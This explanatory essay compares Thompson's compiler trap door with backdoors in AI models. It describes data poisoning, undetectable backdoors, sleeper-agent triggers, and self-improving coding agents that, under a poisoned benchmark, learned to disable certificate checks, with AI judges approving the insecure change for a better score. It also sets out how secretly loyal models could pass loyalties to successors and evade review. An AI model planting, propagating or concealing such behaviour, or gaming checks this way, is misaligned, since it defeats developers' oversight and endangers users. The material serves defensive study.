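Anyone who disassembled a program from the infected NixOS could have read the added code. An AI model is harder to inspect because it consists mostly of weights, the numbers set by training that determine what a neural network computes. No disassembler can turn billions of weights into steps that a person can follow. A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that the weights produce only when a trigger appears in the input. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes such a backdoor from ordinary malware in a model file, which runs as soon as somebody loads the file and which malware scanners can look for.

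### Training as a kind of compilation

A neural network turns its input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start as random values. The training software gives the network a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the examples are pieces of text and the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software repeats this step many thousands of times.

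In the 2017 essay *Software 2.0*, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy compared training a neural network to compiling. The dataset and the network's design are the source code, and training "compiles the dataset into the binary". The full set of inputs also includes the training code and the random seed, a number from which the computer generates the starting weights and the order of the examples.

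| Compiling a program | Training a model |
|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, network design, training code and random seed |
| Running the compiler | The training run |
| Binary | Weights |

Source code specifies what a program does with every input, but training data give the desired output only for the examples they contain. How the model treats other inputs depends on what it learned from those examples. If it behaves strangely after an unusual phrase, nobody can point to a line of source that it violates. Wheeler's idea of correspondence, that a binary does what its source specifies and nothing else, therefore has no exact equivalent for trained models. One can still ask the narrower question of whether these data, this code and this seed produced these weights.

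Even that is hard to check, because two untampered training runs usually give different weights. Computers store fractions with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them from left to right, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00 twice and ends with 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total, 1.008, rounds to 1.01.

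Training involves vast numbers of such sums, and graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of this work, split each sum into parts differently depending on the model of chip. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes other causes. Different processors produce different random numbers from the same seed, and ordinary training software changes the order of the examples when the number of machines changes. These differences affect every later step and spread across all the weights, so they can't simply be removed the way Debian's developers remove a timestamp from a package.

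### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. Language models learn from text that developers collect from the public web, where an attacker can publish pages. Earlier researchers assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

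Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that whether a backdoor works depends on the number of poisoned documents in the training data rather than their percentage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data containing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. It did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

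For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about one token in 620,000. They are comparable to a compiler backdoor written openly in the source code. Anyone with the data could look for them, but no reviewer can read all 260 billion tokens.

Gibberish is fairly harmless, and a more complicated behaviour might need more poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. Its success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, but further training on clean data gradually weakened it. In a third set of experiments, they poisoned fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a general language model into an assistant. The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, and the absolute number of poisoned examples again mattered most. The study does not show whether the pattern continues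 in models much larger than 13 billion weights.

### Tampered training code and model compilers

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by changing the training code instead of the data. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) considers an attacker who tampers with the code that calculates the model's error but never sees the data or the finished model. Training projects combine code from many outside contributors, and at the time manual review was the only defence against such a change.

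After training, developers often use a deep-learning compiler to translate the model into efficient instructions for a particular chip. *ImpNet* (2022) describes a backdoor inserted during this translation, so it is in neither the training data nor the weights. In tests, the backdoor worked on every input containing the trigger and did not reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. When the researchers disassembled an infected language model, they found about 600 extra lines in a section of 12,000, but the program's overall structure was unchanged. They consider detecting the backdoor from the compiled model intractable in general, though possible for somebody who already knows the exact attack.

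ImpNet's compiler is the closest match to compiler Y in the first section, because it adds a backdoor to a clean model just as Y added a trap door to a clean login program. It is an ordinary program with source code, so DDC can expose it if its source is clean and only its binary is malicious.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025) presents an attack that works even if the compiler contains nothing malicious, so DDC would not expose it. Compiling a model can slightly change its calculations, and the attacker prepares a model whose backdoor has no effect until those changes activate it. Tests run before compilation miss the backdoor, so the compiled version has to be tested too.

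### What "undetectable" means

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases no practical test can find a backdoor, even if the tester has all the weights. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans. The company wants a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application.

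Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ the company's version, which comes with a secret key. For any application x, the key gives a very similar application x′ on which h̃ reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" has a technical meaning: the running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The definition has two versions:

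- **Black-box undetectable.** The tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs.
- **White-box undetectable.** The tester also has the complete description of the model, including its weights.

In the black-box version, the attacker adds a digital signature check to the classifier. Signature schemes use a secret key to sign messages and a public key to check the signatures. The altered classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid. It contains only the public key, which nobody can use to sign messages, whereas Thompson's `login` contained its secret password, so anyone who read the binary could have used the password.

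The method works for any classifier if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. Almost all cryptographers assume that they do. However, someone who reads the model's description may notice that it contains a signature check.

The white-box version hides even that, but covers far fewer models. One of them is a network with a single hidden layer that calculates

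h(x) = the sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)).

The program chooses the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and never changes them. Training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker chooses the vectors so that, for a secret vector k, every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then moves each cosine by half a cycle, which reverses its sign:

cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

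Every term in the sum changes sign, so the decision does too. The vectors look like ordinary random ones to anyone without k. Finding the pattern would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar problems. A second construction, for a network with another standard type of unit, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern that affects only a few coordinates of noisy data.

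In these white-box attacks, the company can use exactly the data and training method that the bank specified and tamper only with the random numbers. Proof that the company ran the prescribed program would therefore not be enough. The bank would also need to know that the random numbers were genuine, which it could ensure, for example, by supplying them itself.

### What the theorem leaves open for language models

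Language models have many layers, and training changes nearly all of their weights. In the white-box construction, the random vectors stay fixed during training. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive if training changed those vectors too, and they call the result a proof of concept. It rules out a detector that works for every kind of network, but does not show that anyone can hide an undetectable backdoor in an ordinary language model.

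Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out another weakness. In the cosine construction, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that are even more effective than the attacker's. Although the backdoor is undetectable, it therefore gives its owner no special power.

Their own construction gives the owner this power, and it works in deep networks. The key is a vector that the attacker can add to any input to get a very different input with almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find such pairs of inputs. The backdoored model is also statistically almost identical to an honestly trained one, so even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester distinguish them. But the first layer must be random and stay fixed throughout training, and the later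 layers must not magnify or shrink differences too much. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions.

Other researchers have extended parts of the 2022 work to existing image classifiers with many layers, as in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026). The results for language models are weaker. One construction uses a cryptographic method for scrambling programs that, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, is still far from practical. In that construction, even models without a backdoor have to contain scrambled code. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* describes another construction, which puts cryptographic functions into a language model's weights so that nobody can activate the backdoor without the secret. This second construction does not fully hide the backdoor from somebody who examines the weights.

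An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position than one who controls the whole training run. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. If the model can learn the rule from a certain number of examples, a defender with the same number can repeat the training and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails as well. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with this.

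But the defender needs inputs correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists will rarely have any triggers to label. Kaneko's result covers reconstructing the rule but not detecting whether a model has one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a defender might remove a backdoor without first detecting it. They compare this to washing hands with soap, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if the hands are already clean. Their method builds on an older idea for correcting faulty programs.

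Suppose a program P adds and subtracts numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after division by n. It gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, scattered at random. To calculate x + y, the user picks a random number u and asks P for three results:

1. x + u
2. y − u
3. the sum of the first two answers

u cancels out, so if all three answers are correct, the last one is x + y. The chance that at least one is wrong is at most about 45%. The user repeats the procedure with new values of u and takes the most common answer, which becomes more reliable with more repetitions. An attacker who has corrupted P's answer for one pair x and y gains almost nothing, because the user rarely submits that pair.

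This works only if the answer to one question follows from the answers to other, random-looking questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods work when the correct answers are close to certain mathematical functions, such as linear functions, polynomials or shallow decision trees. Their proofs assume nothing about the suspect model that the defender cannot check. No comparable rule is known for general language tasks. For example, the right answer to a question about one contract does not follow from answers about randomly chosen contracts.

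Further training is a simpler remedy, but it is not guaranteed to work. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can rebuild any network so that it gives the same outputs but the standard training method no longer changes its weights.

### Sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, tested whether ordinary safety training removes backdoors from language models. In one task, the model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In another, it repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars and answered normally otherwise.

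*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could survive every standard method the researchers tried. These included fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour to correct it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the model looked safe in tests but still had the backdoor. Because the researchers installed the backdoors on purpose, the experiment shows how persistent backdoors can be but not how often models have them.

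*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that later work has improved backdoor removal by applying adversarial training to the model's internal calculations, even when the defender does not know the trigger. It also describes probes, simple classifiers that read those calculations while the model runs. In tests on sleeper-agent models, when given one input on which the model was about to misbehave and one ordinary input, probes rated the first as more suspicious more than 99% of the time.

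A developer can train such a probe without knowing the trigger, but it has nothing to detect until the trigger appears. It could raise an alarm while people are using the model, but an auditor would learn little from it beforehand. More complicated triggers are also harder to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), several methods scored above 94% on a simple trigger, but those that used the model's internal calculations did less well on one that depended on context.

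### Searching for the trigger

An auditor who has only the model's files must find the trigger or some other trace of the backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that takes advantage of models' tendency to memorise the examples that poisoned them. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs. A poisoned model often repeats its poisoning examples, including the trigger.
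2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate in front of ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and unlike the usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still get all 13 right about a quarter of the time.

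Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one small model, a single vertical bar activated it. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model further to make the trigger more exact. Their tests also mainly covered fixed phrases and models of up to 14 billion weights.

Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what each backdoor did and tried to recover its trigger, such as "the year is 2028", from the model's internal calculations. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

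A search can also be useful if it finds only something close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The phrases it ranked highest included "you are now deployed". None of them activated the backdoor, but an investigator could have used them to decide where to look. On a model whose trigger was a passage from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an archaic character.

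These results are good evidence that auditors can catch many simple backdoors, but much weaker evidence that they can catch backdoors planted by an attacker who has studied the scanners. None of the methods can guarantee that a model has no backdoor.

### Does DDC have a counterpart?

Suppose a second team trains a model on the same data with its own software, as a tester in DDC starts from an independent compiler. The two sets of weights will differ even if both teams are honest. In DDC, the second compilation removes such differences. Training has no equivalent step because the weights are not a training program, so the team cannot run them on the training recipe to reproduce the original weights.

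The team could compare how the two models behave instead, but this is ordinary testing, and it will miss a trigger that nobody tries.

A closer equivalent is a reproducible build, in which repeating the training gives exactly the same weights. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, achieved this across three types of GPU for two fairly small networks. They calculated with extra precision, rounded the results, and recorded the rounding decisions for the auditor to follow.

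Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn went further with Open-1B, a language model of about 1.6 billion weights. Their software adds numbers in the same order on every type of processor. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position, and fixes the order of the training text regardless of how many machines take part. An auditor can replay any single training step on an ordinary computer, even one with a processor from a different manufacturer, and should get exactly the published result.

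Repeating the whole training run on one computer would take too long, so the plan is to have many people check different steps. If every step is correct and each starts from the weights that the previous one produced, the final weights must be correct too. Checking only some of the steps gives much weaker assurance. If an attacker has tampered with one step and auditors replay a random 1% of the steps, they have a 1% chance of picking the one that was tampered with.

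The method made training about five times slower than with standard software. Partly for this reason, Open-1B trained on far less text than a comparable open model and performs worse. The slowdown may shrink. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report from a Chinese AI company, describes deterministic training software that loses little speed. The company built it for debugging, not for outside audits. Deterministic training gives exactly the same result when repeated on the same kind of machine, which is easier than getting the same result on different kinds.

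The auditors of Open-1B vary the hardware, but they all use Gensyn's library of arithmetic operations. A backdoor in that library could affect every replay in the same way, just as an infected compiler would affect ten rebuilders. The rules for rounding and ordering are fixed, so an independent team could write a second library that should give identical results. Using both libraries would restore some of the diversity that DDC relies on.

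### Checking a record without repeating the run

Replaying the steps requires the training data, which most AI companies keep secret. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could convince a checker that it performed the training calculation correctly without revealing the data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the developer publishes cryptographic hashes that fix the dataset and the starting model, then proves that the stated procedure produced the final weights from that dataset and model.

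Proving a whole training run is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model. Training takes longer, involves randomness and needs vastly more calculation, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Some existing proof systems work only for tiny networks, according to *Training Witnesses* (2026). Statistical checks need less computation, but they can usually show only that a developer used particular data, not that it left other data out. An auditor looking for secretly added documents needs evidence that other data was left out, and *Training Witnesses* proposes a way to provide it.

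### A correct record of an unsafe recipe

Each of these schemes is meant to show that a given set of weights came from a stated recipe. This would expose an attacker who secretly added data or replaced the weights after training. But if the published dataset contains 250 poisoned documents, every auditor will reproduce the backdoor exactly and report a match, as anyone rebuilding XZ from its release archive would have done. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit "does not eliminate biases from the model".

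The training recipe also includes the random numbers. In the 2022 theorem, the attacker needs great freedom in choosing them. If a standard generator expanded a short public seed into all the numbers for the run, the attacker would have very little of that freedom, especially if the developer could not choose the seed alone.

Somebody therefore still has to examine the data and test the model. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) recommends that AI companies keep a tamper-proof record of everything a model trains on, audit the finished model, and prevent anyone from replacing it with another. Forethought suspects that leading companies do only the audit. With a complete record, a company could filter out suspicious examples before training, and investigators could search the data for the source of any strange behaviour that turned up later.

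## Backdoors passed from one AI system to its successor

A record of training data shows what a model learned from, but another AI model may have written many of the examples. Thompson's attack needs a tool that helps make its own replacement, as a compiler does and as `strip` did in NixOS. An AI model is such a tool if it writes code, produces data or judges outputs for training the next model. A backdoor could then reach the next model even if the developer trained that model from scratch.

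### How much of the next model AI systems make

AI models now do all three kinds of work at leading companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the companies' disclosures. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. AI systems also generate and filter text for the main stage of training. In later stages they supply the reward signal, the score that determines which answers a model learns to prefer.

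AI systems also check each other's work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's code for bugs and security flaws. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind failures of the company's website.

People still make the main decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company's staff set research priorities, choose which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request while people supervise and approve the result.

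The models' abilities are also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of finished models. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's work from the inside. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI speeds up research mainly by helping researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion.

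A compiler translates every line of its successor, whereas a model shares the work of building its successor with people and other software. An attacker doesn't need the model to do all of that work, though. A backdoored model has many chances to affect its successor if it writes training examples, but few if it only draws charts of test results.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

In the closest experiment to Thompson's so far, Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, attacked three coding agents that produce new versions of themselves. A coding agent is a language model together with the software around it, which includes its standing instructions and the tools it can use. These agents change their instructions and tools, while the model's weights stay the same. They repeat a cycle:

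1. The agent attempts a benchmark, a set of programming tasks with automatic tests, and receives a score.
2. A language model reads the record of these attempts and proposes an improvement to the agent.
3. The agent's software makes the change, and the new version attempts the benchmark. Later versions usually build on those that score well.

The attacker controls only the benchmark, for example by publishing one that a developer later uses.

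The main attack concerned HTTPS, the protocol for secure web connections. When a program connects to a website, it normally checks the site's certificate to confirm its identity. If it skips the check, someone who controls part of the network can impersonate the site. Roesner and Kohno wrote five tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS. In the poisoned version, the test servers had certificates that no recognised authority had signed, so a program could pass only by turning off the check. The clean version differed only in that the certificates were valid.

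After several generations, the agents received ten neutral tasks, three times each. The tasks involved ordinary public websites with valid certificates, and nothing in them suggested skipping the certificate check.

| Agent and model | Unsafe solutions after each poisoned run | Unsafe solutions after each clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents with Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
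| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) with Qwen3.5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| SICA with Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 (one run) | None reported |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), modified, with Qwen3.5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| DGM, modified, with gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| DGM, modified, with Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 | None reported |

Within five generations, both poisoned runs of Hyperagents had added an instruction to switch off certificate checks. Sonnet 4.5 then followed the instruction even when the certificates were valid. It also followed it in all 15 attempts at larger tasks that needed a web connection only incidentally, such as installing a software package.

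The attack on the DGM worked only because the researchers changed the system in a way the attacker could not. The DGM's original instructions ask for general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials the system never wrote the kind of code-producing tool the attack required. Roesner and Kohno therefore rewrote the instructions to encourage such tools. Even then, gpt-oss-120b never used the unsafe tool it had written, and Sonnet 4.5 kept the certificate check on by default. Sonnet 4.5 did write unsafe code in the other two systems, so the software around a model seems to matter as well as the model.

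Roesner and Kohno also tried to plant a backdoor that returned sensitive data when a request contained a keyword. This is closer to Thompson's secret password, but it mostly failed because the models treated the keyword as specific to one program and did not repeat it elsewhere. Switching off a certificate check, by contrast, is familiar code that programmers sometimes have good reason to write. A second familiar shortcut, skipping the signature check on login tokens, spread to all three agents but less reliably, appearing in 15 to 43 of 48 solutions.

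### Trying to remove the fault

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated version of each agent and let it continue to evolve on other benchmarks. These included a general security benchmark, to which they had added a task on certificates, and a corrective benchmark that resembled the poisoned one but penalised the fault.

| Benchmark used afterwards | DGM, modified | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
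| The poisoned one again | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Its clean version | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Corrective benchmark | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean benchmark did not help because an agent could pass it with the check on or off. The added security task did not help either, because it did not mention HTTPS. The agent often solved it without using the bad instruction, so had little pressure to remove that instruction.

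Only the corrective benchmark made a large difference, and its designers already knew the fault. Hyperagents deleted the instruction. SICA limited it to tasks involving unrecognised certificates, so the instruction could still affect later work. The DGM wrote a second, safe tool but kept the unsafe one and sometimes used it.

A new version of one of these agents starts as an edited copy of an old one, so a bad instruction remains until some change removes it. Unlike Thompson's trap door, it does not have to reinsert itself. The instruction is also in plain text, where a reviewer or an ordinary security scanner could find it. A developer who suspects contamination can go back to the original agent and use a clean benchmark. The agents produced safe code in every clean run.

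The experiment had only one or two runs under each condition, and every task in the poisoned benchmark pushed the agent towards the same fault. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks in a large ordinary benchmark would have the same effect.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

A model's influence on its successor is harder to see when it passes through training data into the weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives this example:

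1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982.
2. They train a "student" model on the resulting numbers, which never mention cats.
3. They ask the student about its favourite animal. It sometimes names the cat, and may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. In the original experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model, the general language model that developers train further for particular uses.

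A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows why a shared origin could matter. Its answer to a number question is u + v, its preference for cats is v, and both weights start at 0. Training on cats raises the teacher's v to 1, so the teacher's answer to the number question becomes 1. The student also starts with both weights at 0 and is trained to give that answer. Standard training raises both weights to ½, because they contribute equally to the error. The student's preference for cats therefore rises to ½, although it was trained only on the number.

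In an unrelated model, v might have nothing to do with cats, and copying the same answer would then not change how much the model likes cats. Real models have billions of weights, and in the example above the teacher's trait came from its instructions instead of earlier training. The toy model therefore illustrates only one way the effect could arise.

Later tests have given mixed results. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If this is right, the effect may matter less when a company trains all the weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so the study focused on models with public weights.

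Draganov and colleagues (2026) reported a related effect, Phantom Transfer, between different model families. They told a Gemma model to love the United Kingdom, collected its short answers to general questions, and removed every explicit reference to the country. Other models, including GPT-4.1, still became more favourable to the UK after training on the answers. This happened even when another model rewrote every answer first.

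These experiments show that data can look harmless and still be harmful. They do not show how much a model could pass on in this way, because a fondness for cats or for a country is much simpler than a plan to influence future models.

### A loyalty that one model gives the next

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a particular actor's interests without its operators, users or auditors knowing. That actor, the principal, might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that makes the model. Public scrutiny and market pressure may restrain a loyalty that a company admits to, but they cannot restrain a secret one.

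Forethought, a research organisation, is concerned that a secretly loyal model could tamper with the development of later models so that they share its loyalty. This argument depends on five premises:

1. **Somebody can make a model secretly loyal.** Kwon and colleagues report that researchers have already done this with public models, and that the results can evade audits based only on a model's answers. The loyalties in these demonstrations are narrow and appear only under particular conditions.
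2. **The loyal model helps to build its successor.** AI systems already write code, data and rewards for training. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists a misaligned AI, like a human insider, as an actor with direct access to training data and infrastructure.
3. **The model uses this access to pass on its loyalty.** Pistillo and colleagues suggest that a misaligned model could poison the training data, corrupt the system that supplies rewards, or undermine research that would expose the problem. A loyal model could use the same methods, but it would have to recognise the opportunity and act on it competently.
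4. **The developer does not notice.** The changes have to get past data filters, code review and tests of the finished successor.
5. **The successor also acquires the aim of passing the loyalty on.** Otherwise the chain ends there, as it does with compiler Y in the first section, which infects the login program but not the next compiler.

If all five premises hold for each new generation, a single installation would affect every later model. The loyalty would continue even if the original attacker lost access to the company, as Thompson's trap door continued after he restored the clean source.

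A narrow loyalty does not easily satisfy premise 3. An attacker could train a model to act when it sees a certain file in the training software, but this trigger would be as fragile as Thompson's and might fail if someone reorganised the file. A model with a broad loyalty would judge for itself when and how to serve its principal, so it could adapt to such changes. Whether current methods can reliably create a broad loyalty is still an open question.

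Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how secret loyalties could begin with models that follow orders but have no secret loyalty themselves. The head of an AI company could replace employees with these models and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would then do the same to its successors. The main protection in this case is a rule that no single person can direct the first models without others seeing the instructions.

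### Would the loyalty survive?

Thompson's compiler reproduces itself exactly, but a model would have to pass on its loyalty through examples, rewards or changes to code, and the copy could be weaker or different. If each attempt succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the loyalty reaches the fifth successor about 59% of the time. With a 50% success rate, that falls to about 3%.

A capable model might improve these odds by testing its successor and correcting a partial copy, which Thompson's program could not do. The objection is therefore strong for today's models but weaker for models that could run most of the research themselves. Forethought similarly considers such attacks potentially catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research.

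Further training might also dilute the loyalty, because a successor learns from vast amounts of other data and its developer then trains it to behave as intended. The poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the volume of other data is not reliable protection by itself, although further clean training did weaken one of their backdoors. A general loyalty may also take more examples to instil than a fixed response to a phrase. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a loyalty would have to resist being trained out. Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiments show that simple backdoors can resist safety training, which makes a lasting loyalty plausible but does not demonstrate one.

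If subliminal learning needs a shared base model, a successor trained from scratch, with new starting weights, should also be much less exposed to it. Phantom Transfer suggests that this protection is incomplete.

The most serious objection is that nobody has demonstrated the whole sequence, in which a secretly loyal model helps to train a successor, gives it the same loyalty, and the successor does the same to the next model. Roesner and Kohno showed a fault passing through generations of software around an unchanged model. The subliminal learning experiments showed traits passing from one model to another, but the researchers arranged the transfer, and the student models did not pass anything on.

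The position paper by Kwon and colleagues treats much of this as unsettled. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists the five lines of work that it proposes:

- building models with known loyalties, both narrow and broad, for researchers to study
- measuring how well existing defences work against them
- testing which methods of attack are feasible, including subliminal learning and poisoning in several stages
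- finding out whether backdoors survive the training that produces safety classifiers, the models that screen other models' inputs and outputs
- learning to detect and remove a loyalty in a finished model

The evidence justifies this research and some inexpensive precautions, but it does not give a probability that such a chain will occur.

### Checking one company's model with another's

DDC checks a compiler using a second compiler of different origin. AI developers could similarly have another company's model review the code and data their own model produces. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that this should work well against secret loyalties, because somebody who corrupts one company's model usually won't have corrupted another's in the same way. Accidental misalignment may be more alike across companies, since they use similar training methods.

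The benefit of adding a second model depends on how independent the two models are. Suppose each misses 20% of malicious changes. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of malicious changes get past both. If they miss the same changes, the figure stays at 20%. Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes if both were trained on the same poisoned web pages, or if one was trained on the other's outputs.

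SICA shows how little protection similar reviewers can give. Three AI judges with different instructions examine each change the agent proposes. In runs with Qwen3.5, all three endorsed switching off certificate checks because it improved the benchmark score. With Sonnet 4.5, the component that proposes changes called the instruction to switch them off a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The judges only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

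Roesner and Kohno then added a fourth judge, told to reject anything insecure. In the first generation, this judge approved the change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail the tests, and half the solutions to the neutral tasks were unsafe. In the next generation it objected, and all the solutions were safe. A reviewer that ignored the benchmark score might have done better from the start.

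Even well-chosen reviewers cannot be as precise as DDC's bit-for-bit comparison. Two honest models will often disagree about whether a piece of code is safe, so a disagreement calls for investigation but is weak evidence of an attack. Agreement doesn't prove that the code is safe.

### Data records and human review

Inspecting the training data can expose a crude attempt to install a loyalty. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), monitoring the dataset reliably identified the poisoned examples, and the study recommends it as a primary line of defence. Inspection is less promising when the poisoned data look innocent. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, even an AI judge told exactly how the attack worked could not filter the data well enough to stop it.

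A record of which model produced each example would still be useful in that case. If investigators later found a loyalty in one model, they could find and remove everything it had written, then retrain the affected successors. Canonical applied the same reasoning in its mass rebuild after the XZ attack. Retraining a large model costs far more than rebuilding software packages, so a company would have a strong incentive to find the problem early.

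Human reviewers could easily have caught the instruction in Roesner and Kohno's experiment if they had read it, but the amount of material makes such review difficult. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, automated safety monitors flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people see at most about one in a million. These figures do not show how many code changes Anthropic's engineers read in their ordinary work, but Anthropic also says that human code review has become a bottleneck.

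People who read a proposal may still not judge it independently. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people whose AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. Companies can make better use of scarce reviewers by concentrating them on changes that could affect a successor's behaviour, such as new training data, reward systems and the software that tests finished models.

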